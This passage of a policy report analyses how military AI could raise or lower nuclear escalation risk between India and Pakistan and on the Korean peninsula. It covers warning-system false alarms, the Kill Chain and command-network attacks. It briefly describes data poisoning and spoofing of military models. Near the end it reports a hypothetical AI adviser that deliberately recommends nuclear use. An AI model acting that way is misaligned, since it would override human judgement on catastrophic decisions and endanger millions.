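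Indian analysts seem to have written more about the size of China's arsenal than about what Chinese AI could do to India's. Sengupta (2025) argues that India's minimum deterrent is losing credibility against a rapidly growing and technologically advanced Chinese force. The Hoover Institution (2026) warns that the May 2025 conflict should make India more concerned about China's military. Neither warning depends on AI. Topychkanov addresses AI more directly, suggesting that an autonomous platform able to carry nuclear weapons could make a neighbour fear a surprise attack. He applies this to China, India and Pakistan.

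China could also help Pakistan find Indian forces. The Takshashila Institution says Pakistan received Chinese satellite intelligence in May 2025, and the institution expects this to continue. It is concerned about conventional war, but the same images could show Indian nuclear-capable missiles leaving their bases. Pakistan would not need advanced AI of its own if China analysed the images. Sial's argument could then apply in reverse, with India's launchers exposed.

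Submarines are India's best protection against a first strike, but having only one on patrol would leave little margin. Abdul Moiz Khan warns that a country could mistake an ordinary hunt for submarines for an attempt to destroy its second-strike capability. If AI made such hunts more effective, India would have more reason to fear those by Chinese or Pakistani ships.

Threats from China give India a legitimate reason to build longer-range missiles and more submarines, but they do not fully answer Pakistan's concerns. The Agni-V, with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, makes most sense as a weapon against China. The submarine-launched K-15 has a range of about 700 kilometres, so it could reach Karachi from the Arabian Sea but not China's major cities from the Bay of Bengal. If India has begun sending a dozen K-15s to sea, for now they threaten Pakistan much more than China.

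## Short warning times, false alarms and false information in South Asia

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could also start by mistake, without either side planning a first strike. A warning system might report an attack that was not happening, or someone might fake evidence of one, and leaders might have too little time to check whether the report or evidence was real. Regional analysts disagree about whether AI would make such mistakes more common or help prevent them.

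### Under ten minutes

In Topychkanov's collection, Malinda Meegoda puts the flight time of ballistic missiles in South Asia at under ten minutes. A missile fired between the United States and the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour, and Meegoda argues that this extra time made some Cold War crises easier to manage.

Leaders would have less than a missile's full flight time to decide. Even if India or Pakistan could get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, as the US believes China can, only about six minutes would remain to confirm the launch, reach the prime minister, choose a response and send the order. Topychkanov concludes that the region's geography leaves no time to double-check the data.

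Saima Aman Sial argues that Pakistan, fearing an Indian first strike, needs technology that improves early warning and speeds up decisions. Short flight times therefore give Pakistan a reason to want AI in its warning system, but they also make that system's errors harder to catch. In SIPRI's East Asian volume, Saalman describes a similar effect, "strategic time pressure", in which faster fighting pushes commanders to delegate more work to machines.

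However, a country has to decide within ten minutes only if it intends to launch before the incoming missiles land, and Feroz Khan thinks neither India nor Pakistan is likely to do that. Pakistan stores its warheads separately, so on an ordinary day it could not respond to a false alarm with a nuclear launch. It would be more likely to collect its warheads and disperse its launchers, and India might then mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. The ten-minute limit becomes much more dangerous once a crisis has led either side to arm its missiles.

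Meegoda and Kritika Roy both cite the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the Oko satellite warning system reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. Meegoda sees the case as evidence that machines fail and that human judgement matters, but he also thinks the world has avoided catastrophe through luck. An officer facing the same choice in South Asia would have at most a third of the time Petrov had.

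### AI on the escalation ladder

Topychkanov draws on a 2011 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency to set out five steps by which a dispute in the region could become a nuclear war. He then considers what AI might do at each step.

| Step | What happens | Possible role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Military manoeuvres and signals | Surveillance helps leaders assess the adversary; deploying autonomous weapons sends a signal |
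| "Hot" warfare | Covert operations or limited strikes | Surveillance supports the operations; armed drones play a key part in attacks |
| Conventional war | Mobilisation and a precautionary nuclear alert | As before, with more reliance on nuclear warning and command systems |
| Major conventional war | Full mobilisation, air strikes on military targets and a full nuclear alert | As in the previous step |
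| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to attacks on cities | Warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous nuclear weapons are all in full use |

Topychkanov thought some of these capabilities might take decades to arrive. A false alarm would probably do most harm at the third step of the ladder, when governments would start to rely heavily on their nuclear warning systems just as they were putting their nuclear forces on alert.

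A real crisis might not follow this order. Topychkanov notes that nuclear signalling in earlier South Asian crises may have begun during limited fighting or before it.

He considers two risks more immediate than the rest. One is that immature surveillance, warning and missile defence systems will raise false alarms and a government will respond with a preventive or pre-emptive nuclear attack. The other is that China, India or Pakistan will deploy an autonomous aircraft or submarine that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, leading a neighbour to fear a surprise nuclear attack.

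The second risk is partly an old one, because India and Pakistan already fly crewed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, but autonomy could make it worse. An uncrewed aircraft can stay near a border for longer, and a government may send it into more dangerous places because losing it would not kill a pilot. Saalman adds that it can be hard to tell whether an uncrewed vehicle caused a collision by accident or on purpose, which would matter a great deal if the other vessel carried nuclear weapons.

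### How often an alarm would be right

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a system checks for attacks at regular intervals, and one interval in 10,000 contains an attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet intervals. Over a million intervals, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 1,100 alarms, about 9%, would be real.

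| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms in only 0.01% of quiet intervals | 50% |
| An attack in one interval in 100 | 91% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 99% |
| Two sensors must agree, but a tenth of false alarms fool both | 50% |

The original example assumes frequent attacks, which makes the warning system's alarms look more reliable. If each interval lasted one minute, there would be an attack every week. If there were instead one attack in a million minutes, or about one every two years, only one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

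Cutting false alarms by 90% would make alarms much more believable, while software that detected 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely help. Requiring two sensors to agree would help even more, provided the sensors made different mistakes. An AI system could undermine this safeguard by misreading the data from both sensors in the same way.

Relations between the countries also matter. In a crisis, leaders might believe that an attack was 100 times likelier than usual, and therefore that the alarm was 91% likely to be right. If an attack were in fact no likelier than usual, the alarm would be right only 9% of the time. Sethi warns that overestimating a rival's AI can push a government towards pre-emption. The same mistake could make a false alarm more convincing.

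These percentages are invented, and governments may not know the real ones. Sial points out that there has been no nuclear war from which AI could learn how one would unfold. Engineers can count false alarms when there is no attack, but they must use tests and simulations to estimate how the system would perform during one.

### The fear of missing an attack

Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomy, and found that Chinese analysts were much more worried about false negatives (real attacks that a warning system misses), while American military analysts were often preoccupied with false positives (false alarms). The Chinese analysts feared a fast, precise and stealthy American strike that China's sensors would fail to detect.

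A government's choice of warning system depends partly on which error it fears more. In the example above, requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 99%, but doubles the share of attacks the system misses, from 1% to 2%. A government that expects many false alarms and no attacks would accept this, but one that thinks an undetected strike could destroy its arsenal might prefer to rely on a single sensor.

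China may be leaning towards sensitivity and speed in its early warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not require two separate kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates. Chinese researchers have worked on merging data from several sensors into one assessment, which can make it hard to tell which sensor produced a detection. Some hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response.

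Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be very confident about this because China keeps its warning procedures secret. They also found Chinese writers who take false alarms seriously. Writing in the military's newspaper in 2021, one used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. But most of the specific remedies Richter and Tom found were technical, such as better filtering of satellite data, and few were political.

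Pakistan has similar reasons to fear a missed attack, which is why Sial wants better early warning. Meegoda and Topychkanov, who come from Sri Lanka and Russia, are more concerned about false alarms. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), relying more on AI could increase the risks from both kinds of error. Anxiety about falling behind a rival could also lead a state to adopt a launch-on-warning policy.

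### Deepfakes and poisoned data

An adversary could also cause an error deliberately. Roy names two ways to do this. *Data poisoning* means secretly adding misleading examples to the data a model learns from, and *spoofing* means giving a model already in use a false input, such as a fake radar signal. Roy considers machine learning vulnerable because it depends so heavily on data.

Sial worries that people could use deepfakes, which are realistic but false videos or recordings made with AI, to spread misinformation on social media and start or worsen a crisis. She says the crisis that followed the attack at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 14 February 2019 demonstrated that manipulated information can lead to escalation. This example supports her general point, but she does not identify a deepfake that played any part in the crisis.

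Sethi imagines an AI-generated video of a national leader making a nuclear threat. Such a video would probably fool the public more easily than it would fool a nuclear command. The other country's prime minister could consult the intelligence services or have the army use its hotline. But these checks take time, and public anger could meanwhile make it harder for the government to back down.

At the Colombo workshop in February 2019, some participants doubted that terrorists would use AI to provoke a war, and Topychkanov leaves open which other actors might. Meegoda takes the threat from armed groups more seriously. He thinks such a group could obtain a cyberweapon like Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and use it against a military or civilian site. The country attacked might blame its rival, because it is hard to establish who is behind a cyberattack.

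Topychkanov does not explain whether the doubters in Colombo questioned terrorists' skills or their motives. Doubts about skill are weaker now that anyone can make a convincing fake with widely available software. A better reason for doubt is that terrorists can cause a crisis between India and Pakistan without AI, as they did with guns and explosives in Mumbai in 2008 and again at Pulwama.

Pakistan would not want India to think Pakistani missiles were coming when they were not, because India might retaliate. It would have more reason to make Indian software overlook real missiles. But even tampering meant to hide missiles could cause panic if India discovered it. In APLN's commentary on South Asia, Sahar Khan argues that leaders who thought someone had manipulated their warning data might act quickly for fear of being paralysed.

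Sethi also worries that quantum computers could break the encryption that protects nuclear orders. She presents this as a danger of AI, but quantum computing is a separate technology, and limits on military AI would not stop it.

### Speed and deniability

Sethi thinks AI could give leaders more time or less. Software that analyses data quickly can show them sooner what is happening, but it can also speed up attacks, which leaves less time for diplomacy. Sethi contrasts this loss of time with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

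The benefit of faster software depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If it cut the planning of an Indian air strike from an hour to ten minutes, commanders could use the other 50 minutes to check the target, or they could attack 50 minutes sooner, which would give Pakistan less time to respond.

Sahar Khan expects speed to be the most immediate problem. She argues that commanders in a cross-border exchange might have only seconds to verify a threat, and that automation bias would lead some of them to trust a mistaken result. For example, a radar could misclassify an object, or a drone swarm could create a misleading picture of the battle. If a commander retaliated before anyone had checked the threat, the fighting could escalate too quickly for political leaders to stop it. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* describes a related problem,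 in which software biases a decision-maker towards acting by making a recommendation it cannot explain.

Khan's other concern is deniability. India has used Israeli Heron drones, and Pakistan has used Turkish TB2s and Chinese CH-4s, so investigators can often identify the type of drone, but they may not know where it took off or whether a proxy group was flying it. Khan thinks routine drone incidents have made retaliation easier, and that in a crisis a government could blame the wrong party while its automated air defences were already responding.

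Deniability can also help prevent escalation, because a government that is unsure who sent a drone has an excuse to do nothing. Drones are deniable even without AI. AI adds to the problem mainly by allowing a drone to navigate without a radio link that might reveal its operator. Khan's account of how a crisis could escalate is plausible, but she gives no example of AI causing this.

### Better sensing as a way to calm a crisis

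Some Chinese experts think AI could make crises safer. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed countries distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly says that faster pattern recognition could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, but it also warns of false positives.

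Experts who worry about AI often accept part of this argument. At SIPRI's Beijing workshop, Russian and American participants warned that automation bias could lead to rash decisions, but also said that faster processing would give people more time to check information. Topychkanov suggests that China, India and Pakistan could use AI-assisted satellite images in a cooperative monitoring agreement, similar to the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, to prevent accidental escalation.

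The alarm calculation partly supports them, since cutting false alarms by 90% would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 50%. Better images could also help. If India saw trucks leaving a Pakistani missile base and its software correctly identified them as fuel trucks, Indian leaders would have one less reason to prepare for an attack.

But suppose the trucks were missile launchers that Pakistan was dispersing because it feared an Indian strike. A clearer image would then confirm that nuclear-capable missiles were on the move, but not that the purpose was defensive. Pakistan would also worry that India could use the same images to destroy the launchers. Software that tracks missiles in flight is less threatening, because India could improve it without learning where Pakistan hides its weapons. The argument that AI could have a calming influence is therefore stronger for early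 warning than for surveillance in general.

### The fighting of May 2025

India launched Operation Sindoor against Pakistan on 7 May 2025, 15 days after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The fighting, which ended in a ceasefire on 10 May, was the first major fighting between the two countries in which India says it made heavy use of AI.

General Sahni, the army's head of information systems at the time, gave the most detailed account in a briefing to reporters on 6 October 2025. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, the army brought together 23 software applications. It combined live data with 26 years of records to predict where Pakistani guns and missile units would be along the border. Sahni claimed 94% accuracy for these predictions. Another application forecast wind and weather up to 48 hours ahead for long-range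 artillery. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that commanders saw data from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen.

Sahni said AI had shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and that a human remained in the loop. ThePrint does not report how much time the army saved or how many predictions the 94% covers. A system that relies on past movements could also make worse predictions if Pakistan changed its habits or moved its guns to mislead the army, even if no one hacked the software.

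India also automated much of its air defence. The Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer* describes an army system that combines data from several radars and allows "automated, real-time engagement decisions". The release, which is written as publicity, credits Akashteer with stopping every incoming projectile on the night of 9–10 May. It never mentions AI, so the system may use machine learning or follow fixed rules. DefStrat, an Indian trade publication, says the air force's own network assigned threats to different units and suggested which interceptors to use. If that is accurate, the network served as a decision-support system in combat.

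Pakistan's use of AI is less clear. The Press Information Bureau lists wreckage that India recovered, including Turkish drones and pieces of Chinese PL-15 missiles. The wreckage shows which weapons Pakistan used, but not whether it used machine learning to guide or coordinate them. Sahar Khan says both countries are adding AI to drones for navigation, targeting and swarming, but she is describing a general trend, not what Pakistan used that month.

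The Indian army concluded that AI had worked and wanted more of it. Sahni called AI a force multiplier and said a large language model built for the military would be ready in about six months. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said the army had not developed the tools for use against any particular country and meant to deploy them along all of India's borders. When a reporter asked whether the army relied too much on AI, he said it was adopting the technology responsibly and in phases.

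Mirza and Mujahid see India's success with AI as a threat to Pakistan, while Nazir and Imtiaz stress the errors India's system might make. The Pakistani experts in the CISS survey worried most about ambiguity and shorter decision times. Sahar Khan cites the May 2025 conflict as proof that crises between India and Pakistan can intensify quickly.

The crisis intensified quickly, but there is little sign that AI was the reason. India's government took 15 days to begin its strikes, so software that saved minutes had little effect on the decision to fight. Once the fighting began, both governments worked to keep it conventional. None of these accounts describes an AI false alarm that influenced either government, although both would have good reason to keep one secret.

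The clearest nuclear danger came from India's choice of targets. The Press Information Bureau confirms that India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division also has its headquarters. Pakistani officers had to judge whether this was a limited attack on an air base or the start of an attack on their nuclear command. They would have faced the same ambiguity if India had chosen and hit the target without AI.

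Automation may also have helped to limit the fighting. If India's air defences stopped most of the Pakistani drones and missiles, they probably saved lives and reduced public pressure to retaliate. But India's claims of success are not enough to show this, and other things may have mattered more, including American diplomacy and both governments' fear of a larger war.

The fighting in May 2025 therefore tested AI in conventional targeting, and perhaps in air defence, but not in nuclear warning. Neither government is known to have had only a few minutes to judge a report of incoming nuclear missiles. The army's planned language model could bring AI closer to that kind of judgement. If senior officers used it to summarise intelligence in a crisis, it could influence what they believed Pakistan was about to do much more directly than a program that predicts a gun's position could.

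## AI, pre-emption and the US alliance on the Korean peninsula

India and Pakistan could each answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of their own, but South Korea has better AI than North Korea and no nuclear weapons. South Korea is much richer and has far stronger technology companies. North Korea has about 60 warheads and fears that a war would begin with an attempt to destroy them or to kill Kim Jong Un. Saalman concludes in SIPRI's East Asian volume that North Korea arguably worries more than any other country in the region about its inferiority and about *decapitation*, an attack that removes a country's leaders. She thinks these worries make AI and rapid response more attractive to it.

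South Korea relies on the United States for nuclear protection, so a South Korean conventional missile strike could start a nuclear war that South Korea could not fight alone. Malik (2026), writing for APLN, argues that North Korea's doctrine of pre-emptive nuclear use has created a security dilemma for South Korea, a situation in which a country's efforts to protect itself can make its opponent feel less safe.

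### The peninsula in 2019

Neither Korea had much military AI when SIPRI published its East Asian essays. Hwang Ji-Hwan wrote that South Korea was in the "initial stages" and short of data, investment and expertise. He also blamed slow bureaucracy and weak cooperation between the armed forces and industry. South Korea had nothing like Project Maven, the US programme that uses AI to search drone video. Its smaller projects included an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle and ADAMs, a private company's reasoning software that might one day help commanders. Hwang expected the country's strength in information technology to help it catch up soon.

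Hwang called North Korea a "black box". The available evidence was mostly civilian: a program that played Go, speech and face recognition software, and a translation tool. In 2016 Kim Il Sung University's journal published a method of classifying sounds with a deep belief network, an early type of neural network. The method relied heavily on older work by the Canadian researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Hwang concluded that North Korea was imitating foreign research and was well behind the South. The journal article is fair evidence of what one university could do, but it provides little information about the army. Hwang still expected military uses in the near future, because North Korea had advanced so quickly in cyber operations.

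The South Korean army was planning a drone unit, Dronebot Jeontudan, mainly to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. In a war, the unit could also attack with swarms. Su Fei thought it could weaken North Korea's nuclear deterrent, depending on how well it worked. She also thought that drones could reduce miscalculation by improving surveillance in the peninsula's steep mountains.

In cyberspace, North Korea was the more aggressive side. Su warned that AI could help its hackers find unknown flaws in South Korean and American computer systems. If the hackers got into nuclear command and control, the US promise to defend South Korea might lose its effect. Meanwhile, Americans were discussing "left of launch" cyberattacks, which would disable a North Korean missile before it took off.

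Su's other concern was that a drone might carry a nuclear weapon. North Korea had about 300 drones according to a 2016 United Nations report, or 1,000 according to South Korean experts a year later. But she thought a nuclear-armed drone was unlikely in the near future, because the technology was difficult and sanctions kept North Korea from getting the parts. A North Korean drone that crashed in the South in 2017 had no automatic landing system.

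Su judged that the state of technology limited AI's overall effect on nuclear risk, although she warned that either country might make a sudden advance and that civilian AI could spread to North Korea. Her reasons are stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Sanctions were a good reason to doubt that North Korea would develop a nuclear drone, but they did not restrain South Korea's drone unit, and Su wrote that the South had the money and skills to put AI into unmanned systems.

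Doubt about nuclear drones did not last long. In March 2023, North Korean state media announced tests of Haeil, an underwater drone said to carry a nuclear warhead. South Korea's military called the claims exaggerated. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, the volume's two nuclear engineers, were worried about nuclear-powered drones, but Haeil probably runs on batteries.

### South Korea's programmes since 2019

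Suon Choi, a research fellow at KIDA, describes a military that has moved from discussing AI to using it in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026). Her brief, written for APLN, covers both systems in service and many plans.

| System | What the AI is meant to do | Status or target date |
|---|---|---|
| Border and coastal surveillance | Analyse camera footage, replacing or assisting sentries | In use |
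| LIG Nex1 command software | Analyse reconnaissance in real time and issue commands | 2027 |
| Combined US–South Korean command system | Analyse the situation and support decisions | 2029 |
| Hanwha loitering weapon | Detect targets in flight and launch suicide drones at them | 2029 |
| KAI "AI pilot" for the KF-21 fighter | Fly alongside crewed aircraft | After 2030 |

Only the surveillance system is in use. The defence ministry also wants an "AI staff officer" by 2028. In August 2025 it announced an AI assistant that would handle administrative work at first and support policy decisions later, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*.

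South Korea's spending on military AI is rising from a low base. Choi reports that the 2026 budget for AI-based command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. That is about 0.2% of a defence budget of 65.8 trillion won, though, like India's figure, it excludes software bought as part of a weapon. She also mentions a goal of 500,000 "war drones". The entire AI budget would come to about 285,000 won (roughly $200) per drone. The government has separately promised more than 3 trillion won by 2027 for ten defence technologies, including AI.

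Many of the recent reforms address the problems Hwang listed. The government plans "data safe zones" at five sites, where companies can develop AI with military data after officials remove identifying details. In January 2026 the ministry gave a new deputy minister responsibility for AI and opened an AI planning bureau, because authority had been scattered among the ministry, the procurement agency, the armed services and research institutes. The government still needed these measures more than six years after Hwang's essay, which suggests that the obstacles he described were hard to remove.

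The strongest pressure to adopt AI comes from a shortage of soldiers. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute reports that South Korea's armed forces have shrunk from 600,000 to 450,000 and may fall to 350,000 by 2040. In *전작권 전환보다 동맹 확장이 먼저다* ("Expanding the Alliance Comes Before Transferring Wartime Command"), Yang (2025) complains that personnel and maintenance take about 70% of the budget and that the country invests too little in AI and unmanned systems that could replace the missing troops.

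Yang nevertheless wants the military to adopt AI gradually. He told Korea Pro, a news service, that border surveillance was a logical place to start because front-line units had already collected plenty of data there. Mistakes in border surveillance also tend to do little harm. If software mistakes a deer for an infiltrator, a patrol wastes an hour. The army has no comparable data on how North Korea would prepare a nuclear attack, and an error in judging whether one was coming could be disastrous.

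### North Korea's AI-equipped drones

Most information about North Korean military AI comes from the country's state media. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that Kim ordered the mass production of suicide drones in November 2024, watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and called AI a top priority for modernising weapons that September.

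On 29 October 2026, Kim Jong Un attended a drone exhibition and weapons demonstration at Wonsan. South Korea's unification ministry called it the first North Korean exhibition devoted entirely to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). In photographs of the event, analysts noticed racks of small attack drones similar to the American Switchblade 600 and a tailless stealth drone that North Korea had not shown before. Some mock targets looked like South Korean howitzers, American tanks and radar vehicles.

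The photographs of a drone hitting a vehicle don't show whether software or a pilot found the target. "AI-equipped" might mean that a drone recognises tanks, or only that it keeps flying when someone jams its radio link. But the war in Ukraine has given North Korea a new source of expertise, which neither Hwang nor Su foresaw. South Korean intelligence says North Korea has sent more than 16,000 people to help Russia in the war since October 2024, and that they have gained experience of drone and electronic warfare.

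North Korean hackers have also used AI to invent identities that get them inside foreign technology companies and to improve the malware they use to steal cryptocurrency and defence secrets, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* cites a Google finding that more than 57 state-backed hacking groups, some of them North Korean, use AI. Su was right to expect North Korea to use AI in cyber operations, but there is no public evidence of the break-in to nuclear command systems that she feared.

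Drones may affect nuclear risk more by weakening air defences before a missile attack than by carrying warheads. In *북의 핵·재래식 무기 결합 대비 급하다* ("The Urgent Need to Prepare for the North's Combination of Nuclear and Conventional Weapons"), Yang (2026) argues that North Korea's army is changing from one that has nuclear weapons into one that can use them. He expects it to attack command networks and the power grid, exhaust South Korea's air defences with cheap drones and rockets, and then send in ballistic and cruise missiles along with tanks.

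The October demonstration fits this description because it combined attack drones with cruise missiles and 600-millimetre rockets, which Kim has said can carry nuclear warheads. An allied commander who saw drones and rockets coming over the border might not know whether this was a raid or the start of a nuclear attack.

### The Kill Chain and its premises

South Korea's plan against North Korean nuclear weapons, the three-axis system, has three parts. Kill Chain would destroy missiles before launch, Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept missiles in flight, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would answer an attack with a large missile strike. When South Korea's Ministry of National Defense announced the retaliation plan in 2016, it named North Korea's leadership as a target. In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the ministry says it now wants an "intelligent" version of the whole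 system that uses AI.

Choi lists the goals for AI in each part of an intelligent three-axis system, an idea taken from a 2022 article in the military's newspaper. In the Kill Chain, AI would identify and track targets and shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. In missile defence, it would predict the paths of incoming missiles, assign interceptors and filter out false alarms. For retaliation, it would manage target lists and assess damage.

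The argument that AI makes pre-emption more credible has four premises:

1. North Korean crews have to move and prepare missiles before firing them, and sensors can detect some of this activity.
2. AI can recognise the activity sooner and speed up the response, so that more strikes arrive in time.
3. South Korea's government would be willing to order the strike.
4. Kim believes all of this.

Supporters of the Kill Chain conclude that Kim will not prepare a nuclear attack, because he would lose his missiles without gaining anything. Critics conclude that he will fire earlier in a crisis, or let his officers fire without his order, because he might otherwise lose the chance. Both conclusions require the same four premises, so a successful test of the Kill Chain would make both more plausible.

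Solid-fuel missiles are making detection harder. In 2023 North Korea unveiled the Hwasong-18, a long-range solid-fuel missile, which Cha and Yang (2023), in *3축체계의 발전 방향* ("Directions for Developing the Three-Axis System"), considered an improvement in North Korea's ability to strike first. Crews do not have to pump fuel into it before launch, so they can spend less time in the open. Arie Koichi, the Japanese officer who wrote on regional security in SIPRI's East Asian volume, thought AI could help find mobile missiles even in forests, caves and tunnels. This seems optimistic for tunnels, because software might infer something from traffic at the entrance but cannot analyse a missile that no sensor has picked up.

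AI makes the most difference when a strike would otherwise arrive slightly too late. For example, a crew might need 20 minutes in the open to prepare a missile, while South Korean officers need 17 minutes to identify the launcher and decide, and their own missile takes 5 minutes to arrive, so the strike lands 2 minutes late. If software cuts the 17 minutes to 10, the strike lands 5 minutes before the launch. But in the 7 minutes saved, someone might have noticed that the launcher was a decoy or that the crew was only training.

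The willingness to strike is the most doubtful premise, because preparations for a test can look the same as preparations for an attack. North Korea fired about ten short-range ballistic missiles on the day of the drone exhibition, its first ballistic launches in 17 days. Software that recognised launch preparations perfectly would have flagged all of them, and a South Korean strike on the launchers in response would have started a war.

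A South Korean president would therefore want other evidence of a coming attack, such as mobilisation or an intercepted order, and AI might help analysts find it.

### South Korean views on the effect

Several South Korean specialists expect AI to strengthen deterrence. Sohn Hanbyeol made this case in a January 2026 newspaper article, which Choi cites. According to its headline, a South Korean–American "AI-nuclear nexus" could also deter North Korean nuclear provocations. Analysts use this term for the links between AI and nuclear command, early warning, target detection and missile defence. The next day, in another newspaper, Sangbae Kim urged South Korea to build up its capabilities where cyber operations, AI and nuclear weapons overlap.

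The foreword to the Korean edition of *Counterforce in Contemporary U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, edited by Roberts (2026), supports a similar view. It argues that very precise missiles and cyber weapons now allow some deterrence without nuclear weapons. It presents counterforce as a way to deny an enemy the use of its nuclear weapons and limit the damage. This reasoning naturally appeals to a country that cannot threaten nuclear retaliation itself. If South Korea could neither stop an attack nor reduce its effects, it would depend completely on an American decision.

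Choi accepts that AI can be a powerful tool against North Korea's missiles, but she is more worried about how the North would react. If its leaders believed that the AI-based system could find and destroy their arsenal, before or after launch, and had less time to decide, they might use nuclear weapons prematurely. In 2019, Arie had also argued that North Korea might be tempted to use them early because it has only a modest number of missiles.

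Choi calls AI a double-edged sword and does not recommend abandoning it. She thinks AI monitoring of the border, for instance, could provide objective data and reduce false alerts. Her warning, like Sethi's in India, carries extra weight because she works at the defence ministry's own research institute.

Yang Gyu Kim of the Korea National Defense University is more cautious. In a 2024 report that Choi relies on, he argues that AI can help both attackers and defenders, so it is too early to say which will gain more.

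In an undated paper in KINU's archive, *북핵 억제‧대응의 쟁점 및 발전 방향* ("Issues in Deterring and Responding to North Korea's Nuclear Weapons"), Cho judges that the American nuclear umbrella is effective and the three-axis system much less so, but wants to improve both. If Cho is right, putting AI into the Kill Chain might add little to deterrence. It could still make North Korea more fearful, since Kim might overestimate the system.

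### How sure Kim would have to be

Whether fear leads Kim to use nuclear weapons early depends on what he expects to happen if he waits. If he waits and no attack comes, he loses nothing. If an attack does come, he could lose both his rule and his whole arsenal. If he uses nuclear weapons first, he is certain to suffer a heavy loss, because the allies would respond. Firing first makes sense only if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from firing first.

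| Situation | Loss if attacked | Loss from firing first | Kim fires first if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the arsenal would survive an attack | 60 | 90 | Never |
| An attack would destroy the arsenal | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| As above, but Kim doubts the American response | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The numbers are invented, but they help explain the disagreement. Supporters of the Kill Chain are right that even if AI made Kim's whole arsenal vulnerable, he would have little reason to fire first in ordinary times, because he would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming. But AI could also create a temptation to fire first that did not exist before, as critics rightly argue, by moving North Korea from the first row to the second.

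The danger is therefore greatest in a crisis, when Kim might see signs of an attack that the allies did not intend. A South Korean drone unit watching missile sites would look much the same during routine surveillance as in the hours before a strike. If the allies added flights because they were worried about North Korean launchers, Kim could become more certain that an attack was coming.

Deterrence also requires him to believe that he will be safe if he holds back. AI can make the threat of a strike more convincing, but not that reassurance. The calculation also leaves out anger, poor information and bad advice, and a frightened leader might act when he is much less than 90% sure.

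Kim could also give officers the authority to launch in advance. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, but it does not specify who would order the strike. Delegating that authority could make Kim more patient, since killing him would no longer prevent retaliation.

Delegating launch authority raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If ten commanders had that authority in a crisis, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the war had begun, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 10%. A South Korean system that seemed able to find and kill Kim could therefore make a deliberate first strike by the North less likely and an accidental one more likely.

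### Attacks on command networks

Choi also describes how an attack on a command system could lead to nuclear war, whether or not the Kill Chain works. AI weapons depend on computer chips, communications and networks, so electronic attacks could disable them. A strike on one important hub might paralyse the whole command system. If North Korea attacked such a hub for a limited purpose, South Korea or the United States might think it was trying to cripple their forces and respond much more strongly.

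The North Korean tactics Yang describes make this more worrying. He reports that in early April 2026 North Korea demonstrated electromagnetic attacks and carbon-fibre bombs, which short-circuit power lines. He says North Korea would use such weapons at the start of a conventional war to blind and confuse the South. South Korean commanders who lost their screens would have to judge whether nuclear missiles were coming next. The more they relied on AI, the less they might be able to see without it, and they might order pre-emptive strikes while their communications still worked.

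The allies could cause the same confusion in North Korea. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI could improve left-of-launch operations by detecting threats sooner, but warns of miscalculation and escalation. A North Korean officer who found malware in a missile's control system could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted information or was about to attack. Su discussed left-of-launch attacks mainly as a way to defeat the North's missiles. If the North expected such attacks to succeed, it would have another reason to fire early.

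### AI and the American guarantee

In the calculation above, Kim becomes readier to fire first if he doubts that the United States would respond. Arie worried that AI could weaken US extended deterrence for both Japan and South Korea. He thought an AI adviser in a nuclear command system could cause a war through error or hacking, or might deliberately recommend nuclear weapons to win a conventional confrontation. AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find, giving China, Russia or the United States a reason to strike first in a severe crisis. He argued that these risks would weaken the American guarantee if they became real.

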